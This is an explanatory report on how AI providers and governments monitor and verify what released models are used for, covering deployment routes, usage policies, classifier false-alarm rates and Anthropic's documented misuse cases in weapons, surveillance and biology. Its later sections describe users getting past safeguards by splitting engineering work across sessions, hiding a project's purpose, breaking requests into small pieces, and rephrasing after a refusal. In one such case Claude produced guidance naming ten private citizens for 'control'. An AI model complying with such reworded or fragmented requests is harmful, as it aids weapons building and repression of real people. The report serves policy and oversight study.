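# Monitoring how AI systems are used after release

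## What does it mean to check how an AI system is used?

Monitoring AI use means gathering evidence about what people do with an AI model after its developer has released it. It is needed because companies and governments forbid certain uses of models that stay available for nearly everything else. A chatbot that teaches cell biology to students must not help anyone make a pathogen more contagious, but users can ask it for both. Keeping the chatbot off the market would prevent the permitted uses as well as the forbidden one, so whoever enforces the rule has to find out what users are doing.

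Developers build a model by training it, a long computation that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on a large body of data. Inference is running the finished model to produce an answer or an action, such as a chatbot's reply or a vision model's label for a photograph. A limit on use is therefore a limit on inference. The provider is the company that runs the model and answers requests, whether or not it also trained the model. The operator is the person or organisation that uses the model for some activity.

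### Three forbidden uses

Military targeting has the fullest public record. The US military plans strikes with the Maven Smart System, software built by the data company Palantir. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS. Vision models find possible targets in live satellite or drone video and mark them with a yellow box on the user's screen. A language model, until now Anthropic's Claude, lets officers question the system in ordinary words. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) adds that commanders can have the combined system list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by importance.

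Rules differ in how much of this they forbid. Anthropic supplied Claude for the work but refused to drop contract terms against fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Under terms like those, whether a strike is permitted may depend on a single human decision by an officer looking at a screen, and the model's own records might not show whether anyone made that decision.

An AI system helps with biological weapons when its answers bring someone closer to making or spreading a dangerous pathogen. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists lower barriers to weapons of mass destruction among the shared risks that could lead even rival powers to cooperate. This kind of help may be hard to detect because the evidence could be just a few exchanges, worded in the same vocabulary that vaccine researchers use.

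In an autonomous cyber operation, an AI agent searches for weaknesses, breaks into a network and moves through it without a person directing each step. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools and a lasting memory. In *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern inference, Ansari (2026) points out that an agent's capability comes from this surrounding software as much as from the model. The operator may run that software on its own machines, in which case the model's provider receives only requests about code.

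### How a model reaches its user

Where a model runs determines what evidence of its use exists and who has it. The basic record is the usage log, which stores requests to the model. Six routes cover most cases.

| Route | Who holds the usage log | Who could switch the service off |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own app, or its API (the connection through which other software sends requests) | The provider | The provider |
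| Resale through a cloud company | The cloud company | The cloud company |
| A dedicated or classified cloud | The customer and its contractors, on classified networks | The customer and its contractors; the US government and Anthropic dispute whether the developer could |
| The customer's own premises | The customer, if it keeps a log | The customer |
| A device such as a drone | The operator, if the device records anything | The operator |
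| Downloaded open weights | Whoever runs the copy, if they keep a log | Whoever runs the copy |

A provider can see the most about how a model is used when it runs the service itself. OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse, by default for up to 30 days, and these may include the user's prompts and the model's responses. Approved customers can have their content left out of the logs, for instance under an arrangement called zero data retention. Providers can also shut off access to a model. Masnick (2026) reported that Anthropic did this in June 2026 with two newly released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after the US government put export controls on them.

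A developer whose model is sold through another company can depend on that reseller to notice when a customer breaks the developer's usage policy, its rules on what customers may do. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to other developers' models through a service called Bedrock. In *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, a page from the guide to its European cloud, the company states that AWS itself stores any retained requests and answers and does not share them with the models' developers. For Anthropic's Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS generally keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, while for most OpenAI models it keeps only the traffic that an automatic filter has flagged. Some developers require human review as a condition of offering their models, but according to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS staff carry out that review and the developer does not see the material.

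A dedicated cloud sets servers aside for one customer, and a classified cloud also cuts them off from outside networks. Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through Palantir's platform, under a partnership that Palantir announced in November 2024. In 2026, after the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, the two sides disputed in court what the company could still see or do on those networks. The government argued that Anthropic might disable its technology or alter the model's behaviour before or during operations, according to an AFP report in The News. Anthropic answered in an appeals court filing that it has no visibility into the technology after deployment and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* describes the same filing as denying that the company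 can manipulate Claude on those networks.

Both sides were arguing a case, and their claims do not quite address the same point. A developer with no access after delivery could still, in principle, have changed the model beforehand. Anthropic replied that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them. But if Anthropic has no visibility after delivery, as its defence holds, it also cannot tell whether the military keeps to the limits the two sides disagreed over.

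On the remaining routes, the provider and the operator are the same party, or nearly so. A customer that runs a model on its own premises writes its own log and can delete it. If a drone runs a small model on board without any connection, the only record is whatever the drone stores. This kind of use is likely to grow because, as Ansari notes, developers can now compress abilities that once needed a data centre into models that run on consumer hardware. Open weights are the extreme case, because anyone can download the trained model and run it without anyone else knowing.

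### Seeing the use

To check whether an AI system is being used within a set limit, someone must see the use, judge whether the rule forbids it, and convince whoever else needs to know. People often discuss these three steps as one problem, which makes monitoring sound either easier or more hopeless than it is.

People who monitor an AI system may see content, metadata or both. Content is what the user asked and what the model answered. Metadata is who asked, when, from where and how much. OpenAI makes roughly this distinction when it separates "customer content" from "system data" such as account information, billing and usage statistics. Some records fall between the two because they reveal something about a conversation without repeating any of it. For example, OpenAI's abuse logs may include the output of classifiers, programs that sort requests or answers into categories such as permitted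 and suspect.

Metadata is easy to collect, and providers already have plenty of it. Ansari examined four large commercial services and found that all of them count the tokens, or word fragments, that each request consumes and link each request to an identified account. Their records of location are less exact, because they show the region to which the service routed a request, which is weaker evidence than the location of the machine that did the work.

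Such data can point an investigator towards a suspicious account. For example, thousands of requests at regular intervals through the night suggest an automated agent. But the data do not show whether the agent is carrying out a criminal break-in or a security test that the network's owner has paid for. The investigator would want the content to tell which it is, and the provider may no longer have it if the customer has zero data retention. The biological case is even harder to detect, because a few dangerous questions barely change the volume of an account's traffic.

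### Judging the use

Reading the full content of a request does not always reveal its purpose either. For example, a provider could read a logged request to sort several hundred satellite images of a city by whether the buildings are intact, damaged or destroyed, and look at every image, without learning what the sorting is for.

The obvious purpose is disaster relief, but the same tool would also serve human-rights monitoring and the military's assessment of its own strikes. In 2019 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit ran a public contest to automate this task, using images of wildfires, floods, earthquakes and other disasters in 15 countries. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Eye In the Sky* presented the contest as a way to get help to survivors faster. *Machine-Learning to Detect Battle Damage Using Satellite Images* (Knight, 2022) surveyed the same research for a US defence information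 centre because some of the methods might carry over to damage from weapons. The survey observes that poor data on wrecked buildings hampers all three kinds of work.

In a targeting system, sorting pictures can contribute directly to the next attack. Klare reports that Maven can review damage assessments after a strike and produce new target lists within minutes. According to Al-Monitor (2026), Maven also scans satellite feeds to detect troop movements or identify targets, so a request to sort pictures could also come at the start of the targeting process.

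Knowing who the customer is sometimes helps, but in the satellite example it would not have been enough. Knight lists the users of the contest's results, including the UN's satellite centre, the US federal emergency agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The last of these also handled the production of vision models for Maven from 2022, according to CSIS. A provider that knew this agency was its customer could not have told from the name alone whether the pictures were for firefighters or for planners of air strikes.

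Most of the evidence that would settle the question is outside the request: the operator's other requests, the software that receives the answer, and the orders the operator is working under. A provider can ask for an explanation, but it then has only the customer's word. AWS reserves the right to ask when its systems find a possible violation, and to suspend a customer who does not respond. A classifier works faster but has the same difficulty telling uses apart, and if the provider sets it to block every ambiguous request, it will block the relief workers too.

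### Convincing someone else

A company enforcing its own terms can stop investigating once it is convinced, because it doesn't have to prove anything to outsiders. It owns the log, decides what the usage policy means, and can suspend an account on suspicion. If it makes a mistake, it loses a customer or misses an offender.

Monitoring gathers evidence of how an AI system is used, while verification gives another party good reason to believe that evidence. For example, a state that wants to know whether another state is keeping a promise cannot read the other state's logs itself. If the other state hands over a log, it may have removed the incriminating part or done the forbidden work on a different machine. Ansari explains that a regulator learns from monitoring what happened, and from verification that the report of it is true. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier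 AI* also defines verification as something that happens between parties, and adds that it must not compromise the inspected system's security or reveal its trade secrets.

Baker and colleagues borrow two terms from computer security. A Prover tries to show that it has complied, whether or not it has, and a Verifier tries to find out the truth. The Verifier has to check that the Prover has described its declared uses accurately and that it has no undeclared ones. Perfect logs from every known data centre would allow only the first check, because undeclared uses could be running in data centres the Verifier doesn't know about.

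Ansari rated how well twenty mechanisms for governing inference would work against different opponents. Thirteen were adequate against a user with few resources, but against a state with large resources that runs the model itself, seventeen were inadequate and three offered partial protection. The ratings are one author's judgement, but the reason behind them is hard to dispute. Nearly every mechanism needs the cooperation of the organisation running the model, which in the second case is the state under suspicion.

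### Why limits on training are easier to check

Much of the existing regulation of powerful models is tied to training. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. None of the threshold rules that Ansari reviewed imposes obligations on inference.

That starting point is practical because training a leading model takes many specialised chips, usually gathered in large data centres, which outsiders can detect and measure more easily than data or algorithms. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also points to the concentration of chip production, since one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. An inspector checking a cap on training would need to establish where the chips are, how long they ran and how much computation they did, but not what the model was for. The check is still far from trivial,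 because a state could hide a data centre or falsify its records.

A forbidden use of AI can be small in scale. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activity that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, and they acknowledge that small models may often suffice for narrow military purposes. Several of their methods work less well below that scale. Sensors that measure a data centre's power consumption would miss a small deployment because its power use would fall within their margin of error. Whistleblowers are less likely to come forward when only a few people know. Security features inside the chips, or devices that intercept data passing between chips, might still catch small-scale use, but many of the technologies that Baker and colleagues discuss do not yet exist or have not been seriously tested.

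Limits on use also require complete monitoring. A training run happens in one or a few places over a known period. Afterwards, the developer can make any number of copies of the model, and each copy can answer requests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says inference is difficult to monitor for this reason, since inspectors must know about all of it and monitor all of it. Good records from 99 data centres are no evidence of how a hundredth is used. A cap on training can tolerate some error because a slightly larger run is only a slight violation, but a single successful request for help with a pathogen may cause all the harm that a limit on use is meant to prevent.

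Checking how an AI system is used can also mean checking what it was used for, which no measurement of computing power captures. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says parties might one day verify whether an AI system was used in a particular field, such as medicine or the military. Its list of what is possible to verify now or soon includes the amount of computing power, its location and how much of it goes to training or to inference, but not what the inference was for.

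## Which uses do providers forbid?

A provider sets limits on a service it runs in its usage policy, which customers accept with its other terms. A developer that releases open weights can state limits only in the licence that comes with the download. Both documents mix output rules with purpose rules. An output rule forbids a type of answer, such as instructions for making nerve gas, whatever the user wants it for. A purpose rule forbids using an answer for a particular purpose, even if the same answer would be acceptable for another. Anyone who can read the usage log can check an output rule, at least roughly, but checking a purpose rule requires facts that the log may not contain.

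### Anthropic's rules

Most of the present wording of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026. The earlier weapons clause, which the policy-tracking website ConductAtlas recorded in May, covered weapons and "weaponization and delivery processes". Anthropic now also forbids putting weapons on drones or other vehicles, and developing or operating software or components for weapons, such as those for targeting and fire control. It is less clear how much of this is new in practice. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Anthropic describes most of the rewrite as a clarification of what it already enforced.

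Anthropic forbids every step towards a biological weapon, from design to deployment. It also forbids any attempt to make a biological agent deadlier, more contagious or harder to treat. Its cyber rules forbid breaking into systems, writing malware and building tools to compromise many systems at once, but allow security testing with the system owner's permission. Its surveillance rules forbid tracking a person without consent, whether live or through data collected earlier, and list "battlefield management" among their examples.

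A new rule covers machines that act on Claude's output without a person approving it, such as vehicles, factory presses or drug pumps. A qualified person must be able to watch the machine and stop it at any time, and the machine must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic. The machine or a separate controller must enforce limits on speed, force and the like that the model's output cannot override. Meeting these requirements does not exempt a machine from the weapons ban, so armed drones remain forbidden.

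Anthropic restricts particular uses of Claude rather than barring whole industries. A missile manufacturer may use it to draft a press release, but not to write guidance software. This suits a product with so many ordinary office uses, but a ban on arms companies would have been fairly easy to check, because a provider can compare its customers with a register of such companies. Under a use-based rule, the provider has to judge what an engineer meant to do with a piece of code, which it can't look up.

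Anthropic gives some governments different terms. It may sign contracts that tailor the restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers, if it judges that the contract and the safeguards limit the harm well enough. Without that exception, the policy would seem to forbid any use of Claude in a targeting system like Maven. Readers of the public policy can't tell which rules a military customer has to follow, because those rules are in a contract.

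Anthropic may warn a user, slow or limit their access, or suspend or close their account if it merely suspects a violation. The warning is a recent addition, according to ConductAtlas. The policy does not require the company to take these steps in order. Automatic safeguards can also block an answer, although a block does not by itself mean that the user broke a rule. People whose legitimate work in cybersecurity or the life sciences keeps triggering the safeguards can apply to have them adjusted through a separate programme for each field.

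### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid developing, buying or using weapons, including conventional and biological ones, and breaking into someone else's computer system. They also forbid monitoring or profiling people's private information without their authorisation, and never allow real-time biometric identification in public places. Users who break the rules may lose access, but they can appeal.

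Customers also need OpenAI's approval before they use its models for national security, law enforcement or intelligence. Each approval covers only the partner, use and conditions that OpenAI has agreed to. OpenAI once had a similar requirement for developers generally, who had to register their applications until November 2022, when the company switched to monitoring for violations instead. Reviewing a use beforehand helps because the customer has to state a purpose, and OpenAI can compare later use with that purpose if it can see the later use.

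In July 2026 OpenAI published the principles behind these approvals. They also apply to its existing work with the US Department of War, according to *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). In the principles, OpenAI rules out mass domestic surveillance and the use of force without "appropriate human judgment", but describes targeting as "not categorically disallowed". A person does not have to decide on every action, but people must make informed decisions beforehand about what type of target the system may engage, for how long, in what area and under what constraints. The usage policy's one-line weapons ban does not include these details.

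Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) does not mention weapons or military use. It forbids content that facilitates violence, illegal acts, malware or tracking people without their consent, but Google may make exceptions where the public benefit outweighs the harm.

Google also used to have a pledge about its own conduct. In 2018, after an outcry over its work on Project Maven, the forerunner of today's targeting system, it pledged not to develop weapons or certain surveillance systems. It dropped these commitments on 4 February 2025, as the privacy group EPIC recounts in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). In the replacement text, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence, the Jersey Evening Post (2025) reported. The change widened what Google may build and sell but did not alter its rules for users, which it last modified in December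 2024.

### Licences for downloadable models

Meta's written policies forbid more military use than those of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids any use related to the military, warfare or espionage, as well as the operation of heavy machinery. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires users to follow this policy.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model under a licence that forbade "military use in any way" (DeepSeek, 2023). But it released the downloadable version of V4 in April 2026 under the MIT License, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change or sell the material for any purpose (DeepSeek, 2026).

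The licence for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* requires users to obey applicable law but does not list forbidden uses. Its detailed conditions are commercial. For instance, a company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement if its group's revenue exceeds 20 million US dollars in any 12 months. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, points out that the licence for the previous model, K2, asked large businesses only to display the model's name.

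Not all Chinese licences are permissive. In its licence for M2.7, MiniMax (2026) forbids using the model to support "any military purpose", and forbids commercial use without its written permission.

| Rules | Weapons and military use | Surveillance | Biology | Cyber operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No weapons work, including targeting software; separate terms for some governments | No tracking without consent | No biological weapons; no making agents deadlier or more contagious | No unauthorised access; no malware |
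| OpenAI | No weapons development or use; national-security work needs approval | No unauthorised monitoring; no live biometric identification in public | No biological weapons | No breach of another's system |
| Google | Not named; general ban on facilitating violence | No tracking without consent | Not named; no instructions for making illegal substances | No malware or phishing |
| Meta, Llama 4 | No military use | No espionage; no collecting private data without a legal right | No activities subject to US biological weapons law | No malicious code |
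| MiniMax, M2.7 | No military purpose | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3 | Applicable law only | Applicable law only | Applicable law only | Applicable law only |
| DeepSeek, V4 weights | No limit in the licence | No limit in the licence | No limit in the licence | No limit in the licence |

### Who has to follow the rules

Anthropic applies its policy to anyone who submits an input to its products, including people who use its apps, developers, customers of cloud companies and resellers, and end users of other companies' products that use Claude. A patient who types a question into a clinic's chatbot may therefore be subject to the policy without having heard of Anthropic. The clinic must disclose that the patient is talking to an AI but need not name the model. A developer who builds an agent is responsible for what the agent does through its tools and connected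 systems.

Resellers have different duties. OpenAI requires prior approval for a platform that gives third parties direct access to its models, but not for an application that only uses a model to power its features. Databricks' *Applicable model developer licenses and terms* lists the models Databricks offers with their developers' policies, which Databricks leaves customers to comply with.

For open weights, the rules reach later users only if each person who passes the model on also passes on the restrictions. DeepSeek's 2023 licence required anyone who distributed or hosted the model to write the same restrictions into their own agreements. Meta and MiniMax have a simpler rule that a licensee may not use the model, "or allow others to use" it, for the forbidden purposes.

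The rules for using a model can also depend on how a customer gets it. A developer who uses V4 through DeepSeek's API accepts DeepSeek's *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026). NVIDIA (2026) hosts a version of V4 Pro under its own trial terms and model agreement. Someone who downloads the weights from DeepSeek's repository has to comply only with the MIT License, so a customer can avoid a host's restrictions by running the model independently.

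### What "all lawful uses" means

Some government contracts permit "all lawful uses" of a model, or its use for "all lawful purposes", unless the contract adds further limits. A list of prohibitions can also rule out uses that the law allows. For example, Anthropic's standard policy forbids a detective from using Claude to follow a suspect's movements, even with a court's permission.

The two approaches also differ in who decides whether a use is allowed. A provider that writes a list of forbidden uses also interprets it, and can cut off a customer based on that interpretation. When the limit is the law, the customer's lawyers usually decide first whether an operation is permitted, and the limit changes when the law does. The provider may disagree, but it would be disputing a government's view of the government's own powers, probably without knowing the facts.

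OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon combines both approaches. It permits "all lawful purposes" but names three red lines, according to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*. By that account, the red line on autonomous weapons applies only where law or policy requires human control, so it would not cover a weapon for which neither does. In its own summary, OpenAI omits this condition and describes the red line as a ban on directing autonomous weapons systems. The Intercept (2026) complained that the company was asking the public to accept such assurances without proof.

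Under Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, the only restriction on what anyone may use the model for is that they must obey applicable law. It may be unclear which country's law applies when the developer is in China and the operator is elsewhere.

### Which clauses can a provider check?

Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that all ten leading developers its researchers examined in 2023 published the uses they forbid, but only three disclosed how they enforced those rules. Enforcement is difficult partly because some rules require much more evidence to enforce than others.

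Output rules are the easiest to check. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* describes one that it added on 8 December 2026. The rule bans using Claude to develop new or better ways of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems that this cryptography relies on for security. The user's reasons don't matter, and the safeguards apply even to security specialists in the verification programme. A reviewer who understands the mathematics could often recognise a violation from the conversation alone. The safeguards may also block permitted work in number theory or on new kinds of encryption. Anthropic expects them to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus model.

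A request to make a pathogen more contagious is a violation whatever the user says it is for. Most of the cyber rules depend on whether the system's owner gave permission, which is recorded in a contract or an email that the provider has probably never seen. A user can also lie about having permission. Consent to tracking raises the same problem, because a spreadsheet of phone locations looks the same with or without it.

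Rules on human control are harder still to monitor, because they concern what people do around the model. Anthropic could cut off a robot arm's access to its model, but it would not see whether the arm stopped. It also may not know whether the rule applies. A customer is exempt from the requirements for machines if a qualified person reviews the commands before the equipment runs them, and a request for those commands could read the same with or without that review.

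### One targeting request under different rules

Suppose an operator sends a model 400 frames of drone video and asks for the coordinates of every covered lorry on a road, largest first. An artillery unit might want that list, but so might a customs service or an aid agency looking for a lost convoy.

An output rule could forbid giving the coordinates of vehicles seen from the air. A reviewer could find violations from the log alone, but the rule would prevent an aid agency as well as an artillery unit from getting the coordinates. None of the policies compared here contains such a rule.

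Anthropic's clause forbids operating software for targeting. Whether the request breaks it depends on how the list of coordinates is used afterward, which the log doesn't record. A request for code to feed the coordinates to a gun would have revealed the purpose, but an operator who knows this can write that code elsewhere and send Claude only the pictures.

Under OpenAI's principles, the same list might be acceptable for an approved military customer, provided a commander had made an informed decision about the type of target, the area and the time limit. That decision would be in an order or a briefing. The operator's records could show that an officer clicked "approve", but not whether the officer had studied the picture or clicked after two seconds. OpenAI wants human judgement to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and warns that reviewers may defer to the system or lack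 the time to assess its output. Judging whether the use met an "all lawful uses" term would require other facts, such as whether the lorries were military objectives and how many civilians were nearby.

Meta's and MiniMax's bans are simpler to apply because nobody has to establish who approved a strike or whether it was lawful. An army breaks the licence if it asks the model to help it choose targets. But an army that runs its own copy of the model doesn't have to show that request to Meta or MiniMax.

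## How does a provider find forbidden use of its own service?

A provider that runs its own service sees the most of how its system is used, but it could not employ enough people to read all the traffic. Automatic checks therefore pick out a small share of accounts, and staff look mainly at those. Anthropic has described this process for Claude in some detail.

### From sign-up to ban

The first evidence comes from account details, such as the email address, the payment card and the network address from which the user connects. Anthropic also asks some customers to verify their identity. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says that individuals must show a physical government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, keeps the images. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering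 misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the company can require this check when someone seems to be reselling access or connecting from a country it doesn't serve, such as China, Russia or Iran, and that it bans accounts that fail.

Even a verified name identifies only the account holder, who may not be the person sending the requests. Criminals steal API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to the provider, and the records then identify the victim as the user. Resellers pass requests from many people through a single account. Anthropic also alleges that the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude. It says one of those customers, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, thought it was using Moonshot's model to analyse surveillance data on a single person, including video from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu.

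Classifiers then check the traffic. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's classifiers as Claude models prompted or trained to recognise particular violations during a conversation. Several can run at once. When one flags a request, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer, or stop the answer altogether. For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic runs classifiers on both the request and the answer, which helps when an innocent-looking question leads to a dangerous reply.

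Some misuse becomes visible only across many conversations. For example, an influence campaign may consist of a thousand political posts in different invented voices, each of which looks ordinary by itself. Anthropic has a model summarise each interaction and then analyse the summaries together to find accounts whose overall activity seems suspicious. When Anthropic first applied this method to Claude's ability to operate a computer, it had people review the flagged users before imposing any sanction. The method needs stored conversations, so it doesn't work under zero data retention.

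Once an account looks suspicious, investigators look for others controlled by the same person or group. A producer of fake news in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Investigators can often link such accounts through shared network infrastructure, and what users write can also identify them. Anthropic found that Iranian propagandists who had hidden their location kept naming their institutions in conversation with Claude. Linking accounts can also bring in harmless work. Of nine accounts that Anthropic tied to a Russian drone team, eight had done only ordinary freelance jobs.

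Human analysts also start investigations. They look for unusual jumps in an account's activity, compare the company's data with outside reports, and watch forums where offenders talk. Sometimes another provider alerts them. A report from OpenAI about repeat offending on its own platform led Anthropic to an account in Kenya that was producing political posts in batches of 50, written to look like spontaneous opinion. All three large US providers have also publicised attempts to copy their models by collecting answers in bulk and training a rival on them. OpenAI has drawn attention to these attempts since early 2025, and Google published a tracker of them in 2026.

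Providers usually punish forbidden use by banning the account. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. It doesn't break the total down by reason, and the bans also cover breaches of its ordinary terms and use from unsupported countries. Mass sign-ups may explain much of the number, since a single copying campaign could use thousands of fake accounts. The total is therefore a poor measure of use for weapons or surveillance. Users made 398,000 appeals in the same period, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed. This share can't be taken as the error rate for all bans, because appeals amounted to only about 3.5% of bans and people with fake accounts have little reason to appeal.

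### Why most alarms are false

Because serious violations are rare, even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider handles a billion exchanges a day and that one in a million is forbidden, which makes 1,000 a day. A classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless exchanges. A second check, equally accurate but with independent errors, then examines everything the first one flagged.

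| Stage | Forbidden exchanges | Harmless exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
| Flagged by the first check | 900 | About 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by both checks | 810 | About 1,000 |

After the first check, only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. At one minute per alarm, the provider would need more than 2,000 reviewers working eight-hour days. After the second check, almost half the alarms are real, and a small team could read them all, but the provider misses 190 cases a day instead of 100.

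The mistakes in the second row shrink so fast only because the example assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently, and real checks don't. Two classifiers process the same text, so a vaccine researcher's question about how a virus evades immunity may trigger both for the same reason. If the second check cleared only 90% of the first one's false alarms, 100,000 would remain, and fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. Running the second check on all the traffic might not recover many of the missed cases either, because wording that obscures a request's purpose enough to get past one classifier will often get past another.

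Anthropic ran into this problem with a classifier for questions about nuclear weapons, which it built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. Anthropic reported that, in tests on hundreds of artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous ones and raised no false alarms. On real traffic, however, it flagged people discussing news from the Middle East. A second step, which summarised several flagged conversations together, correctly cleared them because it had more context than the classifier. Giving a second check different evidence is probably the best way to make it useful.

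The test result is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a classifier raises no false alarms on 300 harmless prompts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a billion exchanges would produce ten million false alarms. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that a different set of safeguards increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. That is almost four times the false-alarm rate in the example, although some of those refusals may have been correct.

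A provider catches a larger share of forbidden use when it counts accounts instead of exchanges. Someone who spends weeks writing missile software sends thousands of requests, and a few alarms may be enough to bring an investigator to the account. Counting by account doesn't help when someone needs only one answer about a pathogen, because the classifier has only that exchange to flag.

### Software for weapons

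Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and the copying of models. Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases, so the number of cases doesn't indicate how common each kind is. The company also had reason to look vigilant, because it was planning to sell shares to the public at the time (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). But the report does record several failures of the company's safeguards.

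Of the six cases that concern conventional weapons, three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four of the six, people were developing weapons or software for them. Anthropic says it found all four through internal investigations into suspected weapons work, but it mostly does not say which signal started those investigations.

The group in Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. It divided the engineering work among several copies of Claude, with one writing guidance code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Classifiers and other safeguards blocked many requests but missed some, partly because the group hid what the software was for and split the work across sessions. The group also fired a rocket in a test that seems to have failed, since its members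 asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. Anthropic does not say when the activity began, and it has no evidence that the group put a working weapon into service. Before it was banned, the group had built a simulation toolkit that runs without Claude, so the ban may have only slowed the project.

Only the Russian drone case has dates for estimating how long the work lasted. A small freelance team began building a swarm of explosive drones in mid-May 2026, so the work lasted at most about three and a half months within the period the report covers. The design let an onboard model choose targets, including people, and order the detonation without human approval. The team loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. Its members claimed funding from Russian state bodies, including the Ministry of Defence, but Anthropic couldn't verify this and judged that the team was not a state entity.

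One Chinese user was working on the twelfth version of software to plan the jamming and suppression of air defences. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Account data and content flagged by the safeguards pointed to Chinese research institutions, including the military's Academy of Military Sciences. Another user posed as a US defence manufacturer while drafting a specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system. Anthropic thinks a Chinese manufacturer was responsible but couldn't identify it.

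The remaining two cases involved procurement and intelligence gathering, which are harder to recognise. A buyer at a Moscow design bureau asked Claude for price requests, tender documents and lists of suppliers, and Anthropic concedes that each request looked mundane by itself. But the buyer's briefings to a director openly described the plan as a way round European trade controls. Anthropic never established who the final customer was for some of the orders. The other user, in China, spent dozens of sessions collecting public information on microwave weapons and their suppliers.

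### Surveillance systems

The surveillance cases date from January to July 2026, and the report again gives few start dates. A single subscriber, probably a consultant in Mali's capital, Bamako, used Claude to engineer one of the largest systems, Lakana 360. It monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks for the state intelligence service. At the subscriber's request, the part that writes a dossier on any phone number did not require a warrant. Anthropic doesn't explain how it noticed the account. The platform runs on the customer's premises with local models, so the ban ended Claude's help with the engineering but did not stop the system. Anthropic cannot see whom the service watches with it.

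In June Anthropic caught another surveillance platform at the pilot stage. The user was feeding Claude social media posts in batches of about 25 and asking for each author's location, demographic group and political leaning. The work closely matched a brochure from the surveillance vendor S2T, which the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023. This match helped Anthropic identify who was probably behind the work. Anthropic found no evidence that the operators had used the later stages, such as infiltrating private chat groups, against real people.

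Several Chinese users stated their purpose almost openly. They told Claude to act as an analyst for the government, and one said they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. These statements helped Anthropic work out who the users were, but the automatic safeguards did not reliably stop them. In one case, Claude refused to write a report on suppressing unrest, but after the user rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". In another case, Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention.

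Requests for surveillance tools are harder to judge than requests to profile a named dissident, since much of the code resembles ordinary web development. Anthropic found that Claude refused openly abusive requests from two Iranian units, which used 16 accounts between them, but did not refuse many of their requests for software. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from another Iranian user, but the safeguards did worse when the user broke the work into small pieces. Anthropic was highly confident that the two units belonged to Iran's security apparatus. It attributed an attempt to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria to a contractor for Chinese state security, but with low confidence.

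### Biological research

The five biological cases show more of what the classifiers did. In the first, in May 2026, a classifier blocked Claude from helping with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, so that it would spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work can contribute to vaccines, but Anthropic still investigated the blocked request because the applicants planned to do the research at a military institute.

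| Research | What gave it away | How long it ran | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | A blocked grant application | Start unknown; access resumed within days of the ban | Blocked the application |
| Bird flu in mammals | Not stated | Several weeks | Confined the work to weaker models |
| Orthopoxviruses, the smallpox family | Not stated; the logins used the same proxy servers as a banned group of accounts | Days for the account; about an hour for the grant application | Let it through |
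| Animal venoms | Not stated; the ban was for use from an unsupported region | Not stated | Largely let it through |
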